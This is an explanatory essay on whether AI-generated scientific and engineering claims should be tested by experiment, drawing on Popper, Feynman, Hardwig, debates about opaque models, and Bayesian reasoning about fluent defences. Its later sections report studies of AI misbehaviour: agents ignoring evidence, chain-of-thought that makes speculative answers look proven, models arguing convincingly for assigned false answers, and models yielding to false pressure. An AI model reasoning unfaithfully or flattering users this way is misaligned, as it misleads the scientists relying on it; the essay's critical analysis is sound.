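# Should AI-Generated Scientific and Engineering Claims Be Tested by Experiment?

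## Why science tests claims instead of settling them by argument

AI systems now propose new materials, drugs, engineering designs, mathematical proofs and explanations for experimental results, and they can argue fluently for them. Suppose a chemist gives a language model the measurements on a new solid electrolyte, the layer of a solid-state battery that lithium ions travel through, and asks why the ions move so slowly. The model answers that an impurity has formed between the crystal grains and is blocking the ions, and it has a sensible reply to every objection the chemist can think of. But nobody has yet made a sample without the impurity and measured how fast the ions move through it.

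The traditional advice to the chemist is to wait for that measurement. This advice is more than three and a half centuries old, and there are good reasons for it, but it has exceptions, some so large that scientists could not work without them.

*Verification* means checking a claim by something other than the argument offered for it, such as a measurement, a recomputation or a machine-checked proof. An *experiment* is one kind of verification: an intervention on the world, or a measurement of it, whose result could have contradicted the claim. Plenty of verification needs no experiment. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) describes how NASA lost the $125 million Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because of a mix-up between pound-based and metric units in its thruster data. Someone could have caught the error by redoing the calculation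 with the units written out.

The chemist's case contains two sorts of claim. "Conductivity will rise if you remove the impurity" is a *prediction claim*, a statement of what people will observe under stated conditions. "The impurity blocks the ions" is a *mechanism claim*, a statement of why something happens. A mechanism claim commits its author to more because it also implies what will happen under other conditions, such as in a thicker sample or in a different electrolyte with the same impurity. The range of conditions over which either sort of claim holds is its *regime*. For example, measurements at room temperature don't show how the electrolyte will behave in a car parked outside in winter.

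### Where the norm comes from

The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, first met in November 1660 and adopted the motto *Nullius in verba*, "take nobody's word for it", in its charter of 1662. The Society says the motto expresses a resolve to withstand authority and to check all statements against facts determined by experiment. The Latin shortens a line in which the poet Horace says he is not bound to swear by any master's words. Greg Dawes complains on a University of Otago blog that popular books keep translating it as "nothing in words", which would make it a slogan against argument itself, when the founders were objecting to accepting claims on authority. The motto doesn't mention experiment. That demand comes from the Society's explanation of the motto and from its early practice, since by 1662 it employed Robert Hooke as Curator of Experiments to oversee demonstrations.

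The philosopher Karl Popper later made a more specific complaint against persuasive explanation. In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (1957), he recalls doing social work in Vienna in 1919 with the psychologist Alfred Adler. Popper told Adler about a child who did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler immediately used the theory to explain the case, though he had not seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that he supposed Adler would now count this case too, making his experience thousand-and-one-fold.

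Popper was troubled that Freud's and Adler's theories could explain any human behavior. He came to see this as a weakness, not the great strength their admirers saw, because a theory that fits whatever people do does not predict what they will do. For example, suppose one man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another gives his life trying to save the child. On Adler's theory, the first man needs to prove to himself that he dares to commit a crime, and the second that he dares to attempt a rescue. Freud's theory attributes the first man's act to repression and the second's to sublimation.

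Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that the sun bends passing starlight, so stars close to the sun should look slightly displaced. Arthur Eddington's expedition photographed such stars during the eclipse of 1919, when the sun's glare did not hide them, and astronomers could then compare the plates with night-time photographs of the same stars. A definite absence of the shift would have refuted the theory. Popper concedes in a footnote that older physics, on a certain view of light, yields about half the effect, so the size of the shift mattered as well as its presence. Popper concluded that evidence supports a theory only when it comes from a risky prediction, one that people would have expected to fail had they not known the theory, and that every genuine test is an attempt at refutation. He calls the easily found support that Adler collected "verification", which is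 nearly the opposite of the sense defined above.

In *Seeking New Laws*, given at Cornell University, the physicist Richard Feynman (1964) described how scientists look for a law of nature. They guess the law, compute what the guess implies, and compare the result with observation. If the comparison fails, the guess is wrong, however beautiful it is and whoever made it. Somebody must first check, he added, that the experiment was clean and the calculation correct. Feynman shared Popper's impatience with vagueness. He gave the example of a man who hates his mother, supposedly because she did not love him enough. When it turns out that she loved him very much, the explanation becomes that she was over-indulgent. Feynman's remedy was to state in advance how much love is too little and how much is too much. The chemist can likewise ask the model how much conductivity should rise without the impurity,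 and what reading would count against the explanation.

### What a test adds to an argument

People can build good arguments for false claims, and skill at arguing makes this easier. Any set of measurements fits more than one explanation. If ions move slowly through a material, the cause could be an impurity, a badly shaped sample, or a crystal structure that gives the ions few paths to follow. An advocate of any of these explanations can choose the facts that support it, answer objections one at a time, and adjust the explanation wherever a fact does not fit. Each adjustment may be reasonable on its own. Popper noted that people can always rescue a theory this way, but that doing so lowers or destroys the theory's scientific standing.

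The person arguing for a claim does not control what a measurement shows. Once the chemist has written down what the clean sample should show, neither eloquence nor reputation can change the meter reading. A result that agrees with the claim is meaningful because it could have contradicted it. A third person who distrusts both the chemist and the model can also make another sample. That may be slow, but it does not require the third person to judge which of two clever arguments is better.

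Repetition protects less well against error when everybody knows the expected answer. In 1923 the American zoologist Theophilus Painter announced that humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes. The correct number is 23, but the error lasted until 1956, and some textbooks printed it next to photographs that showed 23 pairs. Researchers could have corrected it from their slides at any point in those 33 years, but some who counted correctly altered or discarded their data to agree with Painter.

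Passing a test does not prove a claim either. Newton's law of gravitation agreed with observation for a long time before astronomers noticed that Mercury's motion differed slightly from what the law predicted. Feynman concluded that a theory that has passed its tests has simply not yet been proved wrong, and that experimenters should look hardest where it seems most likely to fail. He thought that repeating tests only where the law is known to hold would be one way of stopping science.

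### Where scientists do without a test of their own

Nobody can obey the Royal Society's motto literally. The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson (2026) remarks in *Nullius in verba* that the motto looks wildly hypocritical at first glance for a society that publishes journals, because modern science depends on equipment that few people will ever see. *Society's Choices* (1995), a National Academies Press volume, lists the structure of benzene and the role of DNA in heredity among the things that people, including scientists, take on faith.

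*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that we can have good reasons to believe a claim if we have good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons to believe it, even when we have none of their evidence and could not follow it. Its main example is a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. Physicists and technicians spent about 50 person-years on the equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting the data, and the team then went through more than two million photographs to isolate 47 events involving charmed particles, which are short-lived. Many of the 99 would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. Other physicists were also unlikely to repeat the work. Hardwig observes that scientists repeat an experiment only when it is important and something about it seems fishy.

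Philosophers disagree about how to describe this dependence. Hardwig thought that a scientist who relies on a colleague's report has no evidence for the claim itself, only evidence that the colleague knows what he is talking about. Almassi's *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* accepts the dependence but denies that the scientist has no evidence for the claim. Machery's *Science Without Trust* (2025) denies that scientists need to trust each other at all. It argues that they can rely on a colleague's report if they have real indications of the colleague's competence and intentions, much as a baseball manager relies on the best hitters, who miss more often than they hit, on the assumption that they can hit and will try.

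Hardwig himself says that a chain of people vouching for one another must end with someone who has the evidence, and this condition matters more to the question of testing than the dispute does. It makes the motto workable as a requirement that someone has run the test and everyone else has grounds for thinking so.

Mathematics is a different sort of exception, because a valid proof from accepted axioms settles a theorem and no measurement could add to it. It also doesn't matter who wrote the proof. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) observes that the source adds nothing that inspection cannot provide. If the proof is written in a suitable formal language, a program called a proof checker can inspect it. Natural scientists cannot simply adopt this method. As Cornelio and colleagues point out, they have no agreed set of axioms, and quantum mechanics and gravity are not even consistent with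 each other. A chemist might prove that ions move slowly in a mathematical model of the electrolyte, but would still have to measure whether the material in the laboratory behaves like the model.

Some scientists can observe but not intervene. Eddington could not change anything in the sky, but he chose when and where to look, and the star positions he photographed could have contradicted Einstein's prediction, so his photographs were still an experiment. Claims about the distant past can be tested in much the same way, because they imply something about what people should find today. The creationist Ken Ham likes to ask "Were you there?" about evolution, and Paulson replies that he was not there when Ham was born but is sure that it happened. Observers cannot change one thing while holding the rest fixed, so they have to work harder to exclude other causes.

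Finally, scientists use argument to decide which tests are worth running. Feynman received many letters from strangers with ideas about physics, and he compared the writers to a passer-by who tells a man trying to open a safe to try 10:20:30. The man may have tried it already, or he may know that the middle number is 32. Scientists can likewise use what they already know to rule out most guesses before anybody spends money on testing them. They also need argument after a test, to interpret the result. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Karl Popper* explains that in practice a single contrary result does not overthrow a theory, because the instrument or the observer may be at fault. Scientists eventually have to agree to accept a report of what happened, which Popper compared to a jury agreeing on a verdict.

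### When the claimant is a model

Feynman held that it makes no difference where a guess comes from. In the same lecture he imagined a computing machine with a random wheel that would produce hypotheses, work out their consequences and compare them with a list of experimental results. He thought the scheme hopeless, because the possible guesses are infinite and a good one takes cleverness. Language models guess far better than a random wheel, and the slow part is now getting the experimental results to compare with their guesses. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a proof checker returns a result within seconds, while a quantum-mechanical calculation on a candidate material takes hours and yields only a proxy for its stability. An attempt to make the material can take months, and chemists must then interpret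 the result before it counts as evidence.

Language models have made defending a claim as easy as guessing one. A researcher who has answered twenty objections to a claim has usually spent weeks on it and risked their reputation, which readers could take as modest evidence for the claim. A model can defend a false claim for the same few cents as a true one, so its defence should count only to the extent that such defences accompany true claims more often than false ones. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) warn that agents, which are language models set up to carry out analyses by themselves, rapidly produce plausible analyses and can revise them endlessly. This is Adler's method at higher speed. But a model can attack a claim as easily as defend it, and Fa and Culjak propose that scientists use agents chiefly to search for ways a claim could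 fail.

Hardwig's condition is harder to meet here because the chemist's model has not measured the impurity, and nobody can follow all the steps that led to its answer, which philosophers call epistemic opacity. Even the part that people can read is often hard to follow. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) report in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* that current agents' hypotheses, tests and changes of belief are buried in unstructured logs. They built a protocol that makes an agent carry out each of these as an explicit step that people can audit.

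An agent's conclusion also may not always depend on the evidence it has. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) covers more than 25,000 runs of AI scientists, agents that carry out several steps of research, in eight domains. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the recorded runs and revised a belief because of a refutation in 26%. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which researchers withdrew or reversed the evidence behind a question and checked whether the answer changed. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude models averaged 95% on ordinary accuracy but 41% on accuracy grounded in the evidence. Hiding gene names made agents respond more to reversed evidence, which suggests that they had been answering partly from what they already knew. A remembered answer may be correct, but when the model cites the conductivity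 data to support its claim about an impurity, the chemist cannot tell from the citation whether opposite data would have changed its answer.

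## When the output of a system that cannot be inspected deserves belief

Nobody can trace how the language model arrived at its answer about the impurity, but scientists accept some outputs of such systems without checking each one. Biologists, for example, build on protein structures that a neural network predicted and nobody has measured. Philosophers have offered several accounts of when this is reasonable, and they disagree about how much it matters that the system cannot be inspected.

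### What makes a process opaque

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gives the usual definition of epistemic opacity. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know everything about the process that bears on whether its result is right. Humphreys contrasts this with a mathematical proof, which a mathematician can go through line by line. Nobody can do that with the computation behind a large simulation. Some opacity is temporary. For example, a student who does not understand a spectrometer can study it. Humphreys calls opacity essential when human limits prevent the person from ever knowing everything relevant.

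A neural network may not seem to fit this definition, because its owner can print out every number in it. The network is one long mathematical function. It multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear step, and repeats this through many layers. With enough time, anyone who had the weights could recompute an output by hand. But compare it with an ordinary regression that the chemist might fit:

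conductivity = β₀ + β₁ × impurity + β₂ × grain size

Here β₁ is the change in conductivity when the impurity rises by one unit and the grain size stays the same. The chemist can check whether its sign and size make sense. A single weight in a deep network affects the output, but it usually does not represent grain size or anything else in the electrolyte.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a computation. Algorithmic transparency means knowing the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out those rules, and run transparency means knowing how the program and hardware behaved on a particular occasion. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, explains that deep networks lack algorithmic and structural transparency because nobody wrote their rules. Training adjusted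 the weights until the outputs matched the examples, and people cannot read off the resulting rules. A conventional simulation may also have more steps than anyone could check, but its programmers chose the equations and know when they apply.

Scientists can sometimes avoid the problem by using a model they can inspect. Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, points out that many machine-learning models used in science, such as regressions and decision trees, are transparent. On tables of meaningful quantities, these models often predict about as well as deep networks. For predicting protein structures or producing written answers like a language model's, though, no simple model comes close.

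### Opaque outputs as leads

In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, in which someone arrives at an idea, from the context of justification, in which people give reasons to believe it. A hypothesis that came to a chemist in a dream is no worse for that if measurements support it. Duede applies the distinction to neural networks, with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

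1. Opacity is a problem only when the reason for believing a claim is that an opaque system produced it.
2. When scientists use a network's output only to decide what to investigate, their reason for believing the eventual finding is something else, such as a proof or an experiment.
3. So the network's opacity does not weaken that finding.

His main example is a theorem about knots that began with a neural network. A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians describe knots by invariants, quantities that stay the same however someone bends the loop without cutting it. Some invariants are geometric, and others, such as a whole number called the signature, are algebraic. Mathematicians had imagined that the two kinds were connected, but their ideas were too vague to prove.

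Alex Davies, Petar Veličković and colleagues (2021) compiled a dataset of knots and trained a network to predict each knot's signature from its geometric invariants. The network was right about 78% of the time on knots outside its training data, compared with 25% by chance, so the signature and the geometric invariants were probably connected. To find which invariants mattered most, the team averaged |∂L/∂xᵢ| over the training examples for each invariant xᵢ, where L is the loss, a measure of the network's error. A large average means that a small change in that invariant changes the error a lot.

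Three quantities stood out: the real and imaginary parts of the meridional translation μ, and the longitudinal translation λ, which describe the geometry close to the knot. The mathematicians combined them into a new quantity, the natural slope, defined as the real part of λ/μ, and conjectured how it relates to the signature. They constructed unusual knots that broke their first conjecture, revised it, and proved the result. There is a constant c such that, for every hyperbolic knot K,

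|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

Here σ is the signature, vol is the volume of the space around the knot, and inj is the injectivity radius, which measures how narrow that space gets. Twice the signature is therefore close to the slope unless the space is large or very narrow in places.

The proof does not use the network at any step. If a programming error had produced the 78%, the theorem would still be true. Someone might object that the team looked inside the network when it calculated which inputs mattered. Duede replies that the inputs were never opaque, and that the team could have found the same three more slowly by training on different combinations of inputs.

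The separate justification is harder to get outside mathematics. Duede's other case is predicting where aftershocks will occur after an earthquake. The best existing theory had an AUC of 0.583, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A neural network scored 0.85. Researchers compared the network's probability maps with maps of known physical quantities and found that three quantities geophysicists had not considered relevant explained nearly all of the variation in its predictions. Geophysicists can judge a theory built on these quantities by its physics and its forecasts, without referring to the network. But they have no proof that would establish the theory, and the most convincing forecasts would be of aftershocks from earthquakes outside the original data.

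Rathkopf (2026), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, objects that discovery and justification are often intertwined. Scientists decide which leads to follow partly by asking how reliable the source is. The developers of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, got funding because they had theoretical reasons to expect reliable predictions, not merely because the system generated intriguing hypotheses. Many of AlphaFold's predictions are also never tested individually. Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, notes that researchers largely take them at face value in further modelling, such as in drug discovery, and do experiments only much later. Such an experiment may show whether a drug works without showing whether the predicted structure was right.

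Duede allows for this, and names protein folding as a case where people treat the output as a finding in its own right. His argument therefore covers only some uses of a network, even within one project. Suppose a network picks ten promising electrolytes out of a thousand, and the chemist makes and measures all ten. The measurements justify what the chemist reports about those ten. If the chemist also reports that the other 990 conduct poorly, only the network's output supports that claim.

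### Belief in a reliable process

For the 990, the chemist needs some reason to believe the network itself. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, defends computational reliabilism, which builds on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. People can rely on their eyesight in good light, for example, without knowing how the eye works. Durán argues that an algorithm that mostly produces accurate outputs can justify belief in the same way, even if nobody follows its steps.

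Scientists still need grounds for thinking that the algorithm is reliable. Durán calls these reliability indicators and sorts them into three types:

- technical performance, which includes accuracy, error rates, validation tests, robustness and tolerance to a change of domain;
- scientific content, meaning how well the algorithm implements the concepts, theories and laws of its field;
- scrutiny by scientists and others, through debate, experiments, replication and, in medicine, clinical trials.

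An earlier version of the theory, by Durán and Nico Formanek (2018), also listed expert knowledge and a method's history of successes and failures.

Durán does not consider high accuracy alone enough to justify believing a system's output. He discusses a network that Wu and Zhang trained to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces, with a reported accuracy of about 95%. The network implemented no concept or theory of criminality, and no scientific debate followed the findings. Durán concludes that accuracy was the wrong indicator to rely on in this case.

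Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, calls reasoning that relies only on a system's record "brute inductive" and explains why a good record can mislead. A network's record is usually its score on examples held back from training. These come from the same source as the training examples, so the score mainly measures how well the network handles similar examples. Training can also produce many networks that score equally well but behave differently in use. In fields where extreme events are fairly common, even a large test set misses many of them.

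Ordinary instruments can be opaque too, but scientists have better ways to find their limits. Galileo kept improving his telescopes although nobody then could fully explain how lenses magnify. A telescope relies on a regular physical process, so an astronomer can test when it works and expect it to keep working under the same conditions. Simulations rest on principles that their programmers know. Duede argues that a deep network offers neither kind of assurance, so scientists can rarely say in advance when it will fail. In one well-known example, a classifier meant to distinguish wolves from huskies relied on the snow in the background. Testing it on more pictures of wolves in snow would have improved its record without revealing the flaw.

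Philosophers still disagree about whether a good track record is enough to justify trusting a system that cannot be explained. In *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Robertson (2025) reports that Baron thinks people can appropriately trust such a system if they have a sound inductive basis, while Fan thinks its opacity rules this out. Robertson finds Baron's case stronger than Fan allows. Rathkopf argues that past success supports future success only when the conditions are similar in relevant ways, and that judging this takes knowledge of the subject. A zoologist, for example, would know that wolves also live where there is no snow, and could test a wolf classifier on summer pictures to see whether it relies on snow.

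Humphreys raised a different objection in a 2020 lecture, arguing that one sufficiently serious error can make an algorithm unreliable even if it hardly changes the error rate. Durán illustrates this with the European rocket Ariane 5, which broke up about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Its guidance software tried to store the rocket's horizontal velocity as a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767, but Ariane 5 flew faster than Ariane 4 and the value was too large. The software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked properly, so someone who only counted successes would still have called it reliable.

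Durán's answer depends on the cause of the error. If it may be a random glitch, users should run the algorithm again under the same conditions, because a serious error that happens twice suggests a fault. If conditions have changed, they should suspend belief until the old conditions return or someone adapts the algorithm. For example, a face-recognition system tested on uncovered faces may fail when people start wearing masks. If a better indicator of reliability contradicts the one they are using, they should switch to it, as with the supposed criminal faces.

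Sometimes nobody has thought of the relevant factor. NarxCare, a system for assessing patients' risk of opioid misuse, wrongly flagged a woman because prescriptions for her pets were in her name. Durán relies on doctors and researchers to catch such cases, for example by checking the patient's medical history.

Most of this advice helps only after someone has noticed an error, which was too late for Ariane 5. Durán agrees that simply rerunning the algorithm would not have been a suitable response there. His advice about changed conditions would have helped before the launch, because the engineers knew the new rocket flew differently and could have checked whether the software's record still applied. He also doubts that a serious error in one context should always discredit a system in others. BenevolentAI's system identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19, and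 the drug proved effective. But it can also make other viral infections more likely, which is especially dangerous for people with weak immune systems. Durán would exclude those patients from the system's regime and keep relying on the system for other patients.

A reliable system can also leave its user unsure about a single case. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten argue in *Philosophy & Technology* that a doctor with evidence that a system works reliably may still not know that its output for a particular patient is true, because the doctor's belief could easily have been false. Doctors often have to act without such knowledge, but it would help them to know which outputs are doubtful.

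### Catching a model's errors

Rathkopf starts from the assumption that some outputs of generative models will always be wrong. These models produce complex outputs, such as a molecular structure or an essay, instead of a single label. They hallucinate, meaning that they misrepresent their subject in ways that nobody intended and that do not simply copy errors in the data. Rathkopf argues that this is inevitable because the space of possibilities is too large. There are about 10¹³⁰ possible chains of 100 amino acids, and no training set could contain enough information to settle what is possible across such a space. The model has to extrapolate, and it sometimes does so wrongly. Because the model is opaque, nobody can trace the error to a faulty part and repair it.

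He concludes that people should assess the whole workflow. Before drawing conclusions, scientists can use independent knowledge of the subject to discard or flag doubtful outputs. The workflow can then be reliable even though the model still hallucinates.

AlphaFold 3 (2024) predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins and of their complexes with other molecules. It is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a structure remains. Some stretches of protein, called intrinsically disordered regions, have no stable shape, but the model sometimes predicts a compact structure for them.

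The developers first tried to prevent this error by adding to the training data predictions from another model, AlphaFold-Multimer, which represents unstructured regions as long, loose loops. They reported that this greatly reduced the hallucinations, but some remained.

To catch errors, AlphaFold 3 generates many candidate structures and ranks them. One part of the network, trained on the differences between generated and experimentally determined structures, estimates how wrong each candidate is. The ranking also penalizes candidates in which too many atoms overlap, and favors those with more of the protein exposed to the surrounding liquid, because disordered stretches tend to be exposed. The user receives a structure with a confidence score, called pLDDT, for the area around each atom. A biologist can rely on the parts with high scores and be wary of the rest.

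The scores are useful only if they are related to accuracy, so the developers tested them on data they had not used to train the model. The ranking picked out more accurate structures as the number of candidates grew, and low pLDDT scores identified disordered regions. Because of these tests, which relied on other people's measurements, a biologist has good reason to believe a high-scoring region of a predicted structure without measuring that protein, provided it resembles the proteins in the tests. The tests support only predictions of structure, so a claim that a drug will cure a disease by binding to the protein needs separate evidence.

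The second case in Rathkopf is SEEDS, a weather model that deals with errors without finding them. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, forecasters calculate many possible futures from slightly different starting conditions. Each calculation uses a lot of computing power, and forecasting rare events such as cyclones requires many calculations. SEEDS takes a few conventional forecasts and uses a diffusion model to generate many more, typically 512 global weather maps.

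A single map can be a hallucination, showing weather that physics does not allow. For example, a column of warm air has to be taller than a column of cold air to produce the same drop in pressure, so a map could show temperatures and pressures that are each plausible but could not occur together. The developers could not rule this out, and they did not try to remove every such map. With 512 maps, one bad map can change the forecast chance of rain by at most about 0.2 percentage points. The error can be much larger if many maps are wrong in the same direction. Fifty maps that wrongly showed rain would raise the chance by almost 10 points.

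Even if none of the maps is bad, rain on 30 maps out of 100 does not by itself mean a 30% chance of rain, because the maps depend on the modellers' choices and are not random samples of real weather. The SEEDS developers corrected the results for bias and compared them with weather data held back for testing. One of their measures was the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it stays dry. Over many days, a forecaster gets the best (lowest) average score by giving each event its true probability.

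Ramón Alvarado objects to computational reliabilism because he thinks rigorous science requires knowing how and why a model fails, which opacity usually prevents. Rathkopf replies that it is enough to know when errors occur and to understand the subject well enough to deal with them. AlphaFold's developers knew that false structure tends to appear in disordered regions, although they could not say which weights produced it. Rathkopf adds that such knowledge requires a mature science. With a new class of materials, nobody may yet know what a typical error looks like, so it may be impossible to build a reliable workflow.

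### Who can answer for the output

Hardwig held that a chain of people vouching for one another must end with someone who has the evidence. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that opaque AI breaks such chains. Her argument has four premises:

1. Scientists have to depend on work that they cannot check themselves.
2. They may do so only if they can trust someone to answer for that work. Trust here means more than reliance, because a person can betray it, while a machine can only disappoint.
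3. To answer fully for an instrument, someone must understand everything relevant about how it works.
4. Nobody understands this about an essentially opaque AI system.

So nobody can fully answer for the system, and scientists rely on it blindly. Koskinen mentions a small, colorful sticker that researchers designed to fool image classifiers. Wherever they placed it in a scene, the classifiers identified the scene as a toaster, and the reason is still not entirely clear. She accepts Duede's view that opacity does no harm when a system only suggests hypotheses. She also thinks Durán and Formanek describe scientific practice well, but objects that they leave out responsibility.

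Machery would reject the premise about trust, because he denies that scientists need to trust each other at all. Peters accepts the premise but rejects the demand for full understanding. He argues that developers can take responsibility for a system if they can design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and works reliably. He compares them to parents, who are responsible for what a three-year-old does even though they do not fully understand the child's brain. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because taking responsibility for a window the child broke does not enable a parent to vouch for the child's account of how it broke.

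Peters's comparison with scientists is better. Researchers do not have full access to their own thinking either, and the reasons they give may be rationalizations. If answering for a result required fully understanding the process behind it, nobody could answer for a human researcher's results. Peters suggests that science developed replication, reporting rules and other external checks because minds are opaque. He adds that Koskinen's requirement could let companies avoid responsibility for systems they chose to build and sell, though he concedes that the checks on AI may not yet be as thorough as those on scientists.

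Koskinen had anticipated part of this reply. She argues that a scientist's justification has to be public, so that others can examine it whatever went on in the scientist's head, and that for an AI output there may be no such justification. This is a real difference for a predicted protein structure, which comes without an argument that a biologist could check. It matters less for a machine-written proof, which readers can check like any other. (Whether AI claims should meet a stricter standard than human ones is a further dispute.)

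Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, uses AlphaFold 2 as a counterexample to Koskinen, because scientists can properly rely on it even though nobody understands everything it learned in training. Ortmann argues that this reliance requires compelling empirical evidence that the system is reliable in the given context, and trustworthy researchers who evaluated it adequately. On this account, trust in AlphaFold 2 ultimately rests on the people who compared its predicted structures with measured ones. They have no direct evidence about a protein that nobody has measured, but they have evidence about how often such predictions are right.

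Koskinen also worries about value judgments hidden in an opaque system. A tumor detector, for instance, may miss more cancers in exchange for fewer false alarms, although nobody chose that balance. Testing can help here too, because evaluators can measure both kinds of error and a hospital can then decide whether to accept them. But evaluators can only test for harms that someone has thought of.

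### Reliable for which claims

Durán, Rathkopf and Ortmann hold that reliability depends on the context of use, and Duede's criticism of track records mainly concerns use outside the tested conditions. If they are right, someone has to test a system on claims similar to the new one to establish its reliability.

A model's overall accuracy can hide poor performance on one group of materials. Suppose researchers test a model on 1,000 electrolytes, of which 900 belong to well-studied families and 100 to a new one. It predicts 855 of the 900 correctly but only 45 of the 100. Its overall accuracy is 90%, but a chemist who works on the new family should expect it to be wrong more often than right. Accuracy within the family is the better guide for that chemist, although 100 materials give a less precise estimate than 1,000. If the testers divide the materials further, by temperature or type of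 impurity, each group becomes more similar to the new case but has fewer results in it. No formula determines how finely to divide them. The chemist has to know which differences are likely to affect ion movement, the kind of background knowledge that Rathkopf requires.

The language model's answer about the impurity is a claim about mechanism, so the model's accuracy at predicting conductivity would not be a close enough test either. The chemist would want to know how often later experiments had confirmed the model's explanations for slow ion movement in similar electrolytes. If nobody has checked, the chemist can still treat the answer as a lead and test it by making a sample without the impurity.

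## How much a model's own explanation counts as evidence

Even if nobody has checked how often the model explains slow ions correctly, the chemist still has the explanation itself, with its sensible reply to every objection. It would be odd to treat that as worth nothing. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much it is worth:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × P(evidence | claim true) ÷ P(evidence | claim false)

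The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. New evidence multiplies the odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose that 10% of the model's claims about new electrolytes are true (the *base rate*), and that the model writes a fluent defence for 95% of its true claims and 90% of its false ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, so reading a fluent defence should raise the chemist's confidence in a claim from 10% to about 10.5%. Now suppose the chemist instead tests the claim by making a sample without the impurity. The measurement agrees with the claim in 80% of cases where the claim is true (the test's power) and in 5% of cases where it is false (its false-positive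 rate). The likelihood ratio is 16, so a passed test should raise the chemist's confidence from 10% to 64%.

Counting gives the same result. Out of 1,000 claims, 100 are true and 900 are false. Someone who believes every well-defended claim will believe 95 true ones and 810 false ones. Someone who believes every claim that passes the test will believe 80 true ones and 45 false ones.

| What the chemist learns | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | New probability, starting from 10% |
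|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model defends the claim fluently | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 10.5% |
| The model cannot defend it fluently | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 5.3% |
| The claim passes the test | 80% | 5% | 16 | 64% |
| The claim fails the test | 20% | 95% | 0.21 | 2.3% |

The percentages are only illustrative, but in any such case their ratio determines how strong the evidence is. A brilliant defence is weak evidence if false claims get them too. On these numbers, the chemist would learn more if the model got stuck, because that would halve the odds that the claim is true. Asking for more defences wouldn't help much, because it would take 52 independent ones to equal a single passed test, and answers from the same model are far from independent.

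### When an argument carries weight

An argument can substantially raise the probability of a claim when a false claim would have been hard to defend. Suppose the chemist has conductivity readings for twelve samples, and the model has to account for all of them with one adjustable number, the thickness of the impurity layer. If 95% of true explanations can do this but only 20% of false ones can, the likelihood ratio is 4.75, and success raises the claim's probability from 10% to about 35%. The ratio falls towards 1 if the model may leave out samples that don't fit or add more adjustable numbers, which is the freedom Adler allowed himself.

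True claims have more and better evidence behind them, but this may not make them easier for a model to defend. As *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) points out, a model that can invent evidence does not depend on how much real evidence there is. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had language models discuss questions of physics, probability and logic with people while arguing for an answer the researchers had assigned. They found limited evidence that the models argued more successfully for true answers than for false ones, with an advantage only when participants were already very confident of their own answer.

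An argument also counts as evidence when the reader can check each step. The chemist can redo a unit conversion or look up a cited paper, and the support then comes from those checks, whoever wrote the argument. But the checks have to cover every step. If an argument needs ten steps and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60%. Bad steps can also be hard to spot. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) describes models that use subtly illogical reasoning to make speculative answers to hard mathematics problems look rigorously proven. And an explanation in chemistry usually has a step that nobody can check on paper, which here is the claim that the impurity is what holds the ions back.

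### Why false claims get good defences

Training is part of the reason. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers commonly have people compare its answers, then adjust the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. If the raters cannot tell a true explanation from a plausible false one, both get the same reward. Training then makes both more fluent, so the likelihood ratio of a fluent explanation moves towards 1.

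Training for approval may also make a model too ready to agree, in which case the chemist would learn little by arguing with it. In *Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument*, Kelley reports on a University of Arizona study that repeated false statements to seven older models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1. Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same falsehood. All seven gave way more easily on obscure topics, which would include a new electrolyte.

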